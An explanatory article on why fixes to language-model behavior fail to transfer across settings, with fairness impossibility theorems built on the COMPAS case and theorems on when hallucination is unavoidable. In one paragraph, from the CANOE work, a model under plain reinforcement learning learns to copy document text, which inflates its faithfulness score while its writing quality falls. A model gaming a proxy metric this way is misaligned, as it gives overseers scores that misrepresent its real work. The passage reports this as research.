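# Why behavior fixes for language models fail to transfer across settings

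## What counts as a fix, a setting and a failure to transfer

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers train it on a large body of text and then adjust its behavior, for example to make it invent fewer facts, stay closer to a document the user supplies, or treat groups of people more evenly. These adjustments often work on the test the developers had in mind, but on another test the improvement may shrink or disappear, or some other behavior may get worse. Researchers who study fairness in automated decisions found the same problem earlier and explained part of it with mathematical proofs. For language models, most of the evidence comes from experiments.

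In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a method they call CANOE to train models to answer from the text they are given. With the help of another model, they produced 10,000 short questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and in some passages they replaced the true answer with a false one. Training rewarded the model for giving the passage's answer, so its knowledge of the world didn't help on the questions with false answers. After training, the share of news summaries by Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, that contained no unsupported statements rose from 64.2% to 74.4%. On ConFiQA, a test whose documents contain planted errors, the share of its answers that matched the document rose from 58.2% to 80.9%.

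Both changes are improvements for someone who wants to know what a document contains, but the second means more repeated errors for someone who wants the truth. The training did not erase the model's knowledge, since it answered factual questions without a document about as well as before. But a model that can answer a question correctly on its own may still repeat a wrong answer from a document. In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) gave the standard version of Llama-3-8B misleading documents and told it to put the factually correct answer first. On one set of simple facts, it was right 30.2% of the time, compared with 75.8% without a document. Neither group tested the CANOE model with that instruction, but rewarding a model for repeating a document's false answers seems unlikely to help.

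### The terms

A *fix*, such as CANOE, is a deliberate change meant to improve one behavior of a model. A *setting* is the combination of task, data, instruction and measure under which someone uses or tests the model. For example, one setting might combine news articles, a request for a short summary and a program that checks each statement against the article. *Transfer* means that a gain made in one setting also appears in another, such as when training on short questions also improves summaries. To show transfer, a researcher needs scores from before and after the fix in both settings.

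Small changes of setting can have large effects. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of documents that differ only in one claim, which fits the model's knowledge in one version and contradicts it in the other. It measures how much less often a model reports the claim as written when the claim contradicts its knowledge. With the same documents, the gap for Llama-3.1-70B was 26.1 percentage points for a summary, 39.1 for a one-sentence answer, and 2.5 for a near-verbatim extract.

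A fix fails to transfer when its gain shrinks or vanishes in the new setting, or when it harms something else there. The harm can be the reverse of the one in the opening case. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (2024) reports that methods for making models more factual made them follow supplied text less.

*Hallucination* is the usual word for a plausible statement by a model that is false or has no support. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model naming a woman who traveled to Mars. The word covers two faults, and one can occur without the other. If a summary of an article on *Pride and Prejudice* adds a correct date that the article lacks, the date is true but unsupported, so it counts as a hallucination in a test of support but not in a test of truth. It therefore helps to name these two qualities separately.

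Suppose a user supplies a document that gives Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, and asks for the capital. The model might answer in any of these ways:

- "Riyadh." This has *factuality*, agreement with the world, but departs from the document.
- "Jeddah." This has *source faithfulness*, agreement with the supplied document whether or not the document is true.
- "The document names Riyadh, so the answer is Riyadh." The answer is true, but the explanation is not, because the document names Jeddah and the answer must have come from somewhere else. The response lacks *reasoning faithfulness*, which is how far the reasoning a model writes out reflects what determined its answer.

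*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between faithfulness to an input and faithfulness of an explanation. Making a model's reasoning more faithful does not necessarily make its answers better. In one case from *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), training made a model's written reasoning more consistent with the option it chose, but the option was still wrong.

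*Abstention* means declining to answer, for example by writing "I don't know". Whether a model should abstain depends on the evidence, so *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with one document that contains the needed information and one that lacks it. The model should answer when given the first and abstain when given the second. *Calibration* means that probabilities match actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of a set of answers, about 80% of them are correct.

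Two more terms come from statistics. The *base rate* is the share of a group for whom the outcome being predicted occurs, so if 20 of 100 borrowers default, the base rate of default is 20%. *Dataset shift* is a difference between the data developers fitted a fix on and the data people use it on. CANOE's data shifted in this way, from synthetic questions about database entries to news articles.

### How developers apply fixes

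Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to mark invented passages in machine-written summaries, then trained models on both the clean summaries and the marked passages. The most effective of its three techniques, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of the marked words. Different examples can teach opposite behaviors. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides 99,094 samples that train a model to answer from a document even when it contradicts common knowledge. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses examples that train a model to correct a false claim in the first step of its reasoning. That training, together with an explicit instruction, raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy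 on questions containing misinformation from 85.6% to 95.3%.

A common variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several responses, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This requires no example answer to imitate.

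Prompting changes only the instruction, so it takes little work, but its effects are uneven. When Zahraei and colleagues told models to report documents without adding knowledge, opinion or judgment, faithful reporting of contradicting claims rose by 17.5 points in GPT-4o and fell by 6.6 in Gemma-3 12B. Before the change, Gemma had often restated a claim correctly and added a separate disclaimer, which counts as faithful, but the new instruction ruled out the disclaimer.

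Decoding is the step that turns a model's probabilities into words, and developers can intervene there too. Jin and colleagues compute the probability of each possible next word *v* under three prompts: the user's own, one that demands the document's answer, and one without the document. They combine the three as

final(*v*) ∝ user(*v*) × [document(*v*) / memory(*v*)]^λ

A positive λ moves the output toward the document, a negative λ moves it toward what the model learned in training, and a λ near zero leaves the user's version unchanged. The method sets λ for each word based on the user's instruction, how much the document disagrees with what the model learned, and how reliable each one appears.

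Steering acts earlier, by changing the activations, which are the numbers a model computes between input and output. Zahraei and colleagues found a direction in the activations of Gemma-3 27B that separates contradicting documents from agreeing ones. Shifting the activations along this direction raised faithful reporting from 76% to 93% on 100 test cases, but the effect collapsed when the shift was about twice as strong as the one that worked best.

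The remaining option is to rewrite finished text, for example with a second program that compares a summary with its article and deletes an unsupported date. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) separates such repair from prevention, which works through data and training. The difference matters for transfer because a developer can drop a prompt or a rewriting step for any request that does not need it, whereas a change to the model's weights is present in every setting.

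### Four explanations for a failed fix

The criteria may conflict. If a document wrongly gives Jeddah as the Saudi capital and the model must name the capital in one word, its answer cannot match both the document and the world. An *impossibility result* proves that no model can meet a given set of criteria together under stated premises. Theorems on fairness prove this for certain criteria when groups have different base rates. No method, including more data or better training, can remove a real conflict while the premises hold. Experiments alone cannot establish this, since an untried method might work, so a proof is needed. The conflict can disappear if the premises change. For example, if the model may write a full sentence, it can report that the document gives Jeddah but the capital is Riyadh.

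Limited knowledge may set a *frontier*, meaning the best combinations of two goals that a model can reach with given information. Unlike a logical conflict, a frontier moves when the model gets better information. For example, suppose a model would answer 70 of 100 questions correctly but can't tell which 30 it would get wrong. If it abstains on a random half, it gives about 35 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so it loses more than two correct answers for each error it avoids. If it has information that exposes 20 of the 30 errors, it can withhold those 20 answers and still give all 70 correct ones.

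Jin and colleagues also tested each model without documents, which gives a rough way to look for such a limit. Mistral-7B correctly answered 39.4% of ConflictBank questions from memory. Its accuracy fell to 11.4% with a misleading document, and the decoding fix raised it to 37.0%. That left little to recover, so further progress on ConflictBank would need a model that knows more. On CounterFact, the set of simple facts from the opening case, the same model answered 73.0% from memory but only 47.8% with the fix, a shortfall that missing knowledge does not explain.

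*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two possibilities more clearly. It tested six models on questions they had answered correctly unaided, this time supplying a false passage and a correct one. The models chose the false passage's answer in 38.1% of cases when that passage came first and in 3.9% when the correct passage came first. The order of the passages does not indicate which is true, so a knowledge limit cannot explain the difference.

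Sometimes the fix improved a proxy measure but not the thing it stood for. Before settling on CANOE, Si and colleagues tried plain reinforcement learning with rewards for short answers only. The model learned to copy stretches of the document, even when the task called for a full response. Copied text is automatically supported by its source, so the faithfulness score no longer meant anything. A separate rating of writing quality revealed the problem by falling from 64.3 before training to 23.5 after. Such a mismatch can be detected when an independent measure of the same goal disagrees with the proxy. If the second measure concerns a different goal, the disagreement may be a real trade-off.

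A single metric can make a fix look better than it is. Wang and colleagues tested an instruction to use only passages that apply to the question and otherwise to abstain. With this instruction, models were misled about half as often by passages that were true but concerned, for example, the wrong year. This was mainly because they abstained far more, and their accuracy dropped even when the correct passage was present.

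Finally, the fix may be a *brittle method*, which fails in a new setting where a different fix would have succeeded. Si and colleagues compared CANOE with two earlier methods on the model Qwen-2.5-7B. Context-DPO trains on pairs of short answers, and SCOPE was trained on news summaries in this comparison. The ConFiQA score is the percentage of answers that match a faulty document, and the XSum score is the percentage of summaries without unsupported statements.

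| Fix | ConFiQA | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| Context-DPO | 70.6 | 60.2 |
| SCOPE | 47.9 | 68.3 |
| CANOE | 75.2 | 72.4 |

CANOE raised both scores, which shows that the apparent trade-off between short answers and summaries in the first three rows is avoidable on these two tests. CANOE might still fail on a third. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Earlier methods reduced one type of error but made models misread their documents more often, and a different design reduced both problems.

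A single failure can have several of these causes. Zahraei and colleagues suspected that safety training leads models to alter claims they should merely report, so they repeated the later training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without its safety data. After the DPO stage, the gap between agreeing and contradicting documents was 7.5 points smaller on safety-related topics but 4.2 points larger on factual and mathematical documents. They attribute the increase to heavier reliance on the model's own knowledge. Because the two changes partly offset each other, the overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, which on its own would suggest that the safety data hardly mattered.

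## Theorems showing that fairness criteria conflict

The best-known impossibility results on fairness grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters at the news organization obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and looked up which defendants had a new arrest within two years. They counted any score above 4 as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. Their counts give these rates:

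| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica called the program biased because of the two middle rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged, and white reoffenders were much more likely than Black reoffenders to go unflagged. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), relied on the last row, which shows that flagged defendants in both groups reoffended at about the same rate. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company objected that the reporters' statistics ignored the difference in base rates. Other critics of ProPublica's analysis pointed out that the scores were calibrated,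 meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a processing error in the data had raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error makes the figures in the first and last rows of the table too high but barely affects the two middle rows, and it does not settle the dispute.

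### Calibrated scores that treat both groups' outcomes alike

Could a better program have satisfied both sides? Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered scores that express probabilities, and set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
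- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that no method can meet all three conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict every outcome perfectly.

The proof needs only averages. If 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 reoffend, their scores add up to the number of reoffenders among them. The same holds for every other score, so the average score in a group equals its base rate, *p*. Now let *x* be the average score of people who do not reoffend and *y* the average score of people who do. Then

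(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, or equally (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*)

In a group with a base rate of 0.5, this means *x* = 1 − *y*. In a group with a base rate of 0.2, it means *x* = (1 − *y*)/4. The balance conditions require the same *x* and *y* in both groups, and only *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 fit both equations. Everyone who reoffends must then have a score of 1, and everyone else a score of 0. If the base rates are equal, both groups have the same equation, and many pairs of averages fit it.

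When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three fairness conditions without being useful. For example, a program could give everyone the base rate as their score, which would not help a judge distinguish one person from another. Perfect prediction is impossible in most real problems. More records of the same kind would not resolve the conflict, because the theorem assumes that the program has the exact probability for every combination of recorded facts. The theorem also applies to human judges, because the proof does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores.

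### An identity that ties the error rates together

Courts often act on a yes-or-no label instead of a probability. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found the corresponding conflict for labels, using four quantities that anyone can compute for each group:

- *p* is the base rate of reoffending.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but carry a flag.
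- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend but carry no flag.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

Northpointe's defense was that PPV was about equal across groups, a criterion called predictive parity. ProPublica had compared FPR and FNR.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the program correctly flags (1 − FNR)*pN* of them. It also wrongly flags FPR(1 − *p*)*N* of the others. Since PPV is the correct share of all flags, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore

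FPR(1 − *p*)*N* / [(1 − FNR)*pN*] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and solving for FPR gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend. The program flags 400 of them, and a PPV of 0.8 means it also flags 100 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, so FPR is 0.20. In the second group the base rate is 0.2. The program flags 160 of the 200 reoffenders and 40 of the 800 others, so FPR is 0.05. The program's flags are equally reliable in both groups and it misses the same share of reoffenders, but people who do not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in the first group.

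Lowering the first group's FPR to 0.05 would make the groups unequal on one of the other measures. If the program still catches 80% of reoffenders, PPV in that group rises to 0.94, so flagged people in that group are more likely to reoffend than flagged people in the other. If PPV stays at 0.8, the program must miss 80% of the first group's reoffenders.

The identity also gives a rough estimate of how much of the COMPAS gap was unavoidable. ProPublica reports a PPV of 61% and an FNR of 37% for all defendants together. If both groups had exactly these values, their different base rates would still produce an FPR of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, a gap of 16 points compared with the actual 21. Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at a cutoff of 7, which is higher than the reporters' cutoff for a flag that some critics thought was too low. The identity requires some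 imbalance at any cutoff where PPV is equal and the base rates differ.

Unequal error rates can lead to unequal punishment. Suppose a flag adds a fixed amount of time to a sentence. Among defendants who do not reoffend, the average time added then differs between Black and white defendants by that amount times the gap in FPR. With the rates in the table, a ten-month penalty would add about 2.1 months more, on average, to the sentences of the Black defendants in this group. If a flag brings help, such as a place in a support program, the same gap means that a larger share of these Black defendants would receive it.

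### Why a longer list of criteria does not help

Both theorems concern particular criteria, but *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) covers any finite list. It proves that a model can pass every test on the list while the groups still differ in a way that another test would detect, so no such list can certify a model as fair.

Many fairness criteria compare an average between two groups, such as the share of each group that a model selects. Matsui Smola and Smola represent each group's data as a point in a high-dimensional space and call the arrow between the two points δ. A criterion is a direction *v* in the same space. The difference it detects is the dot product ⟨*v*, δ⟩, which is zero when *v* and δ are at right angles. A list of criteria covers only some directions, so δ may point in one that the list leaves out.

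A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose two groups have this makeup:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30, no criminal record | 25% | 35% |
| Under 30, criminal record | 25% | 15% |
| 30 or older, no criminal record | 25% | 15% |
| 30 or older, criminal record | 25% | 35% |

In both groups, half the people are under 30 and half have a record. A model that selects people by age alone, or by record alone, therefore selects both groups at equal rates. But a model that selects only people 30 or older with a record picks 25% of group A and 35% of group B.

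The same construction works for a list of any length. For *m* criteria, we can divide the population into *m* + 2 types and look for a change in one group's shares that keeps the total at 100% and still satisfies every criterion. These requirements give *m* + 1 linear equations in *m* + 2 unknowns, so there is always a solution in which some shares change. The argument requires data with an unlimited number of possible values. With only four types of people, for example, three well-chosen criteria would detect every difference.

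This theorem holds even when base rates are equal, but its standard of fairness is very demanding because any difference between the groups' data counts against the model. A model may fail a criterion that nobody cares about, and a court that cares only about two error rates can check just those two. Longer lists of criteria also leave less of the difference between the groups undetected. In the COMPAS data, the two most informative directions left only 10% of the squared difference, though it took 30 directions to reach that level in a set of Californian income data. These directions come from a calculation on the data and do not correspond to familiar fairness measures.

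### How the older conflicts follow

An infinite list can do what a finite one cannot. For example, checking selection rates at every possible cutoff shows whether a score has the same distribution in both groups. Matsui Smola and Smola consider three properties that infinite lists of this kind can certify:

- Independence: the score has the same distribution in both groups.
- Separation: the score has the same distribution among reoffenders in both groups, and likewise among everyone else.
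- Sufficiency: people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups. Calibration is a special case.

When base rates differ, no two of these properties can hold together for a score that is informative but imperfect. One equation explains most of this:

δ = *p*ₐδ₁ + (1 − *p*ₐ)δ₀ + (*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ)ω

Here δ is the difference between the two groups' scores overall, δ₁ is the difference among reoffenders, and δ₀ is the difference among everyone else. The base rates are *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ. The predictive signal, ω, is the difference between the scores of reoffenders and others within group *b*. Independence makes δ zero, and separation makes δ₁ and δ₀ zero. If both hold, (*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ)ω = 0, so when the base rates differ, ω must be zero and the score has no predictive signal.

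Comparing the groups' average scores is enough to prove the other two conflicts. Calibration requires each group's average score to equal its base rate, and independence requires the groups to have the same average score, so the two criteria cannot both hold when base rates differ. Calibration and separation can both hold with different base rates only if prediction is perfect, as Kleinberg and colleagues showed.

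These proofs do not depend on the theorem about finite lists, which adds a version for scores that pass only some of the tests. If a calibrated score meets the best *m* criteria for separation, its average error is at most 1/(√(*m* + 1) × |*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ|). This guarantee is weak for short lists. With base rates 30 points apart, guaranteeing an average error below 0.1 requires more than 1,100 criteria.

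### Hiding the group and keeping the signal

Some developers try to make the data fair before they train a model. They convert each person's record into new features that hide the group, so that any model using those features will be fair. The same equation limits this approach. Suppose the new features make reoffenders look the same in both groups, and everyone else too. The group with the higher rate of reoffending will then have a larger share of people who look like reoffenders, so the features still reveal something about group membership. Removing this trace requires making reoffenders look like everyone else, and then the features can't predict who will reoffend. This limit applies only when the features must satisfy both independence and separation. Features that satisfy only one of them can still help predict reoffending.

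Matsui Smola and Smola also worked out how much signal remains if the features are only approximately fair:

signal ≤ (ε + ρ) / |*p*ₐ − *p*ᵦ|

For a program that makes a yes-or-no decision, signal is the share of reoffenders it flags minus the share of others it flags. The gap in selection rates between the groups is ε, and ρ is the larger of the gaps in the two error rates. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, a program that flags 80% of reoffenders and 20% of others in both groups has a signal of 0.6. It selects 50% of the first group and 32% of the second, and this gap of 18 points is the minimum for that much signal.

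COMPAS was far from this limit. ProPublica's counts give signals of 0.27 for Black defendants and 0.29 for white defendants, with base rates 12 points apart, so the bound requires ε + ρ to be at least 3.5 points. The actual total was about 45 points, from a 24-point gap in selection rates and a 21-point gap in false positive rates. A different rule could probably have avoided most of this disparity, but its flags would have been less equally reliable across the two groups, and equal reliability was the property Northpointe defended.

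In experiments on COMPAS and two income datasets, three existing techniques for learning fair features mostly ended up well below the bound. A linear program that chose randomized cutoffs for each group reached the bound, up to the point where more signal required unequal error rates. Beyond that point, the frontier depends on the data. The limit is real, but a developer whose fair features predict poorly may also have an inefficient method.

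### Accepting small gaps

The fairness criteria in the theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues require exact equality between groups, which few people demand in practice. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) studied what becomes possible if each measure may differ between groups by a few percentage points.

If two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%, and both have a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20%, the identity gives false positive rates of 20% and 13.3%. If the first group instead has a PPV of 82% and an FNR of 22%, and the second has a PPV of 78% and an FNR of 18%, the false positive rates become 17.1% and 15.4%. The groups then differ by less than 5 percentage points on all three measures. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the same adjustment still leaves a gap of 11 points in false positive rates.

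Bell and colleagues counted the combinations of error rates and PPV that fall within such tolerances, on a grid with steps of one percentage point. The number rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many combinations as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart, especially when both were near 50%.

They then tested 32 pairings of a prediction task and an attribute such as sex or race, drawn from five real datasets. For each pairing, a program searched for a group of people to select that would nearly equalize FPR, FNR and PPV. The search failed for only 3 of the 32. One failure involved a Ukrainian exam outcome with base rates of 4.3% for female and 10.7% for male students, so a small difference in base rates does not guarantee that the search will succeed.

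The search used everyone's actual outcomes, which no real model has in advance. It shows that nearly fair selections are mathematically possible, but a model working from ordinary data might not make them. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that does.

Their results are compatible with the theorems. Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. A bound from Matsui Smola and Smola quantifies this for calibrated scores. Suppose the groups' average scores differ by at most 5 points among reoffenders, and by at most 5 points among everyone else. If base rates are 30 points apart, the average error of the score can be at most 0.05/0.3, or about 0.17, which requires a very accurate score. If they are 10 points apart, the limit is 0.5, which any calibrated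 score meets. A tolerance of 5 points therefore removes the conflict in some populations but leaves a severe one in others.

### Separating the score from the decision

Another premise is that calibration and equal error rates apply to the same output. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) instead requires the score to be calibrated and the decisions based on it to have equal error rates. It proves that both can hold under certain conditions, even when base rates differ.

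Suppose a decision flags 80% of reoffenders and 20% of others in each of the two groups of 1,000 people, whose base rates are 0.5 and 0.2. In the first group, 80% of flagged people and 20% of unflagged people reoffend. In the second, the figures are 50% and about 6%. If each person's score is the reoffending rate among people in their group with the same flag status, flagged people score 0.8 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. These scores are calibrated, and flagging everyone who scores at least 0.5 reproduces the decision with its equal error rates.

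In this example, the method would fail if the court set the cutoff at 0.6, because nobody in the second group would reach it and the error rates would no longer match. In general, the method works only if, in each group, the share of flagged people who reoffend is at least as high as the cutoff and the share of unflagged people who reoffend is below it. Better information about individuals makes these conditions easier to meet.

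Reich and Vijaykumar adjusted real COMPAS scores in this way and removed the difference in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. They also simulated a lender that wants creditworthy applicants to have the same chance of a loan regardless of education. Without any fairness requirement, the lender would approve 79.5% of creditworthy applicants with more education and 66.1% of those with less. The adjusted scores brought both figures to 72.7% and raised the lender's loss from 0.517 to 0.532 on the study's scale. Leaving sensitive information out of the data, a common alternative, raised the loss to 0.591 and lowered the approval rates to 60.3% and 51.8%, respectively.

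The original conflicts remain for anyone who wants more than these two properties. In the example with two groups, flagged people have an 80% chance of reoffending in one group and 50% in the other, so predictive parity fails. The average score of reoffenders also differs, at 0.68 and 0.41, which violates one of the balance conditions. The adjusted scores also contain less information than the original ones, so a lender or judge with access to the originals could make more accurate decisions and would have a reason to use them.

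### Keeping criteria that conflict

Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, argue that developers should keep measuring fairness criteria even when they cannot all hold exactly. People disagree about what fairness means, and each criterion captures one view. If a developer drops the false positive rate to make the list consistent, the evaluation no longer reflects the views of people who care about wrongful flags. Dai and Xiao add that fairness is too broad a concept to have a single definition, so several imperfect measures describe it better than one.

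Their third argument is that training for several conflicting goals can discourage a model from exploiting quirks of its training data. In one of their examples, a medical imaging model did 2% worse on its own hospital's data after privacy training but 5% better on data from another hospital. If their explanation is right, the privacy goal improved transfer. But the example concerns privacy and accuracy, so it does not show that conflicting fairness criteria have the same effect.

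Measuring every criterion shows whom a decision harms, but a court still has to act on one set of labels, so someone must choose which criterion to relax. Dai and Xiao propose that regulators and affected people set a tolerance for each measure according to the context. This is useful when all the tolerances can be met at once, as Bell and colleagues found for many populations. But if two groups have base rates of 50% and 20%, a tolerance of 5 percentage points on every measure may leave only rules that are too inaccurate to use, or none that a developer can find. Someone must then widen one of the tolerances, and widening the one for false positives means accepting more unequal treatment of innocent people. The theorems don't establish which tolerance to widen. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one criterion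 over another.

### One population at a time

These theorems all describe a single population with fixed outcomes and base rates. They show which fairness criteria can hold at the same time in that population, but do not predict whether a model that is fair in one county will be fair in another.

The identity gives the effect of a known change on PPV. If a program still flags 80% of reoffenders and 20% of others when the base rate falls from 50% to 20%, its PPV falls from 80% to 50%. But the identity does not determine whether the base rate will change, or whether the error rates will stay the same when it does, because those depend on the new population and on what the model learned from the old one.

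A fairness fix can also fail on new data when no criteria conflict. Suppose a developer equalizes false positive rates in one county, but they are unequal in another. This involves only one criterion, and some rule can always satisfy it, for example by flagging nobody. The failure must then come from a limit on what can be inferred from the model's data or from a weakness in the method, and it takes experiments to find out which. The theorems about conflicting fairness criteria also don't apply to false statements by language models. Researchers have proved separate theorems about those, with different premises.

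## Theorems on whether hallucination can be avoided

Most theorems on hallucination concern arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a rule. One example is what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday, which a model that never saw that fact can only guess. By contrast, a model that has learned arithmetic can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 even if that comparison never appeared in its training data.

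### Facts missing from the training data

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that a calibrated model invents arbitrary facts at about the rate at which such facts are missing from its training data. They chose conditions that favor the model. The training documents are a random sample from an unchanging source, each contains at most one fact, and none contains an error. The model writes without a prompt. Calibration here applies to the probabilities of the statements the model writes. If it produces each of a group of statements with a probability of one in a million, each must appear, on average across the group, in one of every million real documents.

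Suppose the model writes reports of people's lunches, and half of all real reports describe lunches missing from the training data. If the model is calibrated, its probabilities match the real frequencies, so about half or more of its reports must describe lunches it never saw. It can't tell which of these new reports are true. Plausible false reports vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of its new reports are false, and it hallucinates about half the time.

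Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing gives an estimate. The share of observations that appear exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 500 of 1,000 lunch reports each describe a lunch that no other report mentions, the next report has about a 50% chance of describing a new one. With this estimate, the theorem becomes

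hallucination rate ≥ *s* − miscalibration − 300 × (facts/falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

where *s* is the share of facts seen exactly once and *n* is the number of training documents. The bound holds with at least 99% probability over the choice of training documents, provided that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. With a million documents, half of the facts seen once, a million plausible falsehoods for every fact and perfect calibration, the model hallucinates at least 49% of the time.

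Kalai and Vempala stress that this does not make hallucination inevitable, because a model can give up calibration. A model that only repeats lunches from its training data never invents one. Its miscalibration is 0.5, because half of the real reports never appear in its output, and the lower bound falls to zero. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this pattern, since later training reduced hallucination but made the model's confidence less accurate on a multiple-choice test.

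The bound also does not apply to facts that appear many times in the training data, such as the titles of published papers. Models still invent paper titles, so those errors must have another cause, such as limited capacity to store the titles. A different method, such as database lookup, could remove these errors even if the database contained nothing beyond the training data.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on data they constructed, so they knew which statements were true. They trained simple models, which choose each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. They also trained language models on short biographies and deliberately made them miscalibrated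 by repeating some training examples. Repeating as few as 5% of the examples cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. Repetition makes a model overconfident about facts it has learned, which leaves less probability for invented ones.

### From writing responses to judging them

Kalai and Vempala's model receives no questions and never abstains. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues removed both restrictions in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026). Their theory rests on a reduction, a proof that one problem is at least as hard as another. Any model that writes responses can also judge them, by calling a response valid if the model's probability for it is above a threshold. A calibrated model that rarely wrote falsehoods would therefore be a good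 judge. So if valid responses are hard to recognize, a calibrated model cannot avoid writing errors.

The judge faces a test in which half the items are valid responses, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half are errors, chosen at random. Let |V| be the number of possible valid responses and |E| the number of possible errors. The judge accepts a response if the model's probability for it exceeds 1/|E|. If err_iiv is the share of items it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and err is the share of the model's own output that is false, then

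err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the responses the judge accepts and those responses' share of the training text.

The proof considers the judge's two possible mistakes:

- It accepts an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes this one with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.
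- It rejects a valid response. If δ is zero, the model gives the rejected responses the same total probability as the training text does. Valid responses can take up at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The remainder goes to errors.

For example, a model with no information about a person's birthday might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the correct one. It therefore misclassifies the valid half of the test, and err_iiv is 0.5. With one valid date, 364 wrong ones and δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is almost identical.

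Now suppose the training text always gives a date, but the model always writes "I don't know", which counts as valid. The model puts all its probability on a response that never occurs in the text, so δ is 1. The bound falls below zero, so it no longer implies that the model makes errors.

The first phase of training pushes δ toward zero. If δ were large, the model could predict the training text better by scaling the probabilities of all accepted responses by a common factor, and training would make that change. Later training has no such effect, and Kalai and colleagues expect a model adjusted to avoid hallucination to be poorly calibrated. The theorem therefore explains why errors arise in the first phase. In the same paper, they attribute the persistence of errors in finished products to tests that reward guessing over abstaining.

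Judging can be hard because the facts have no pattern, as with birthdays, or because the model is poor. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, choose each word from the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence beginning with "He", such a model uses only "out of" to choose the next word. If it must choose between "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time on average. A model that uses the whole sentence avoids the error without needing more facts. A lower bound on errors for one family of models may therefore not apply to a better design.

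### A bound from facts seen exactly once

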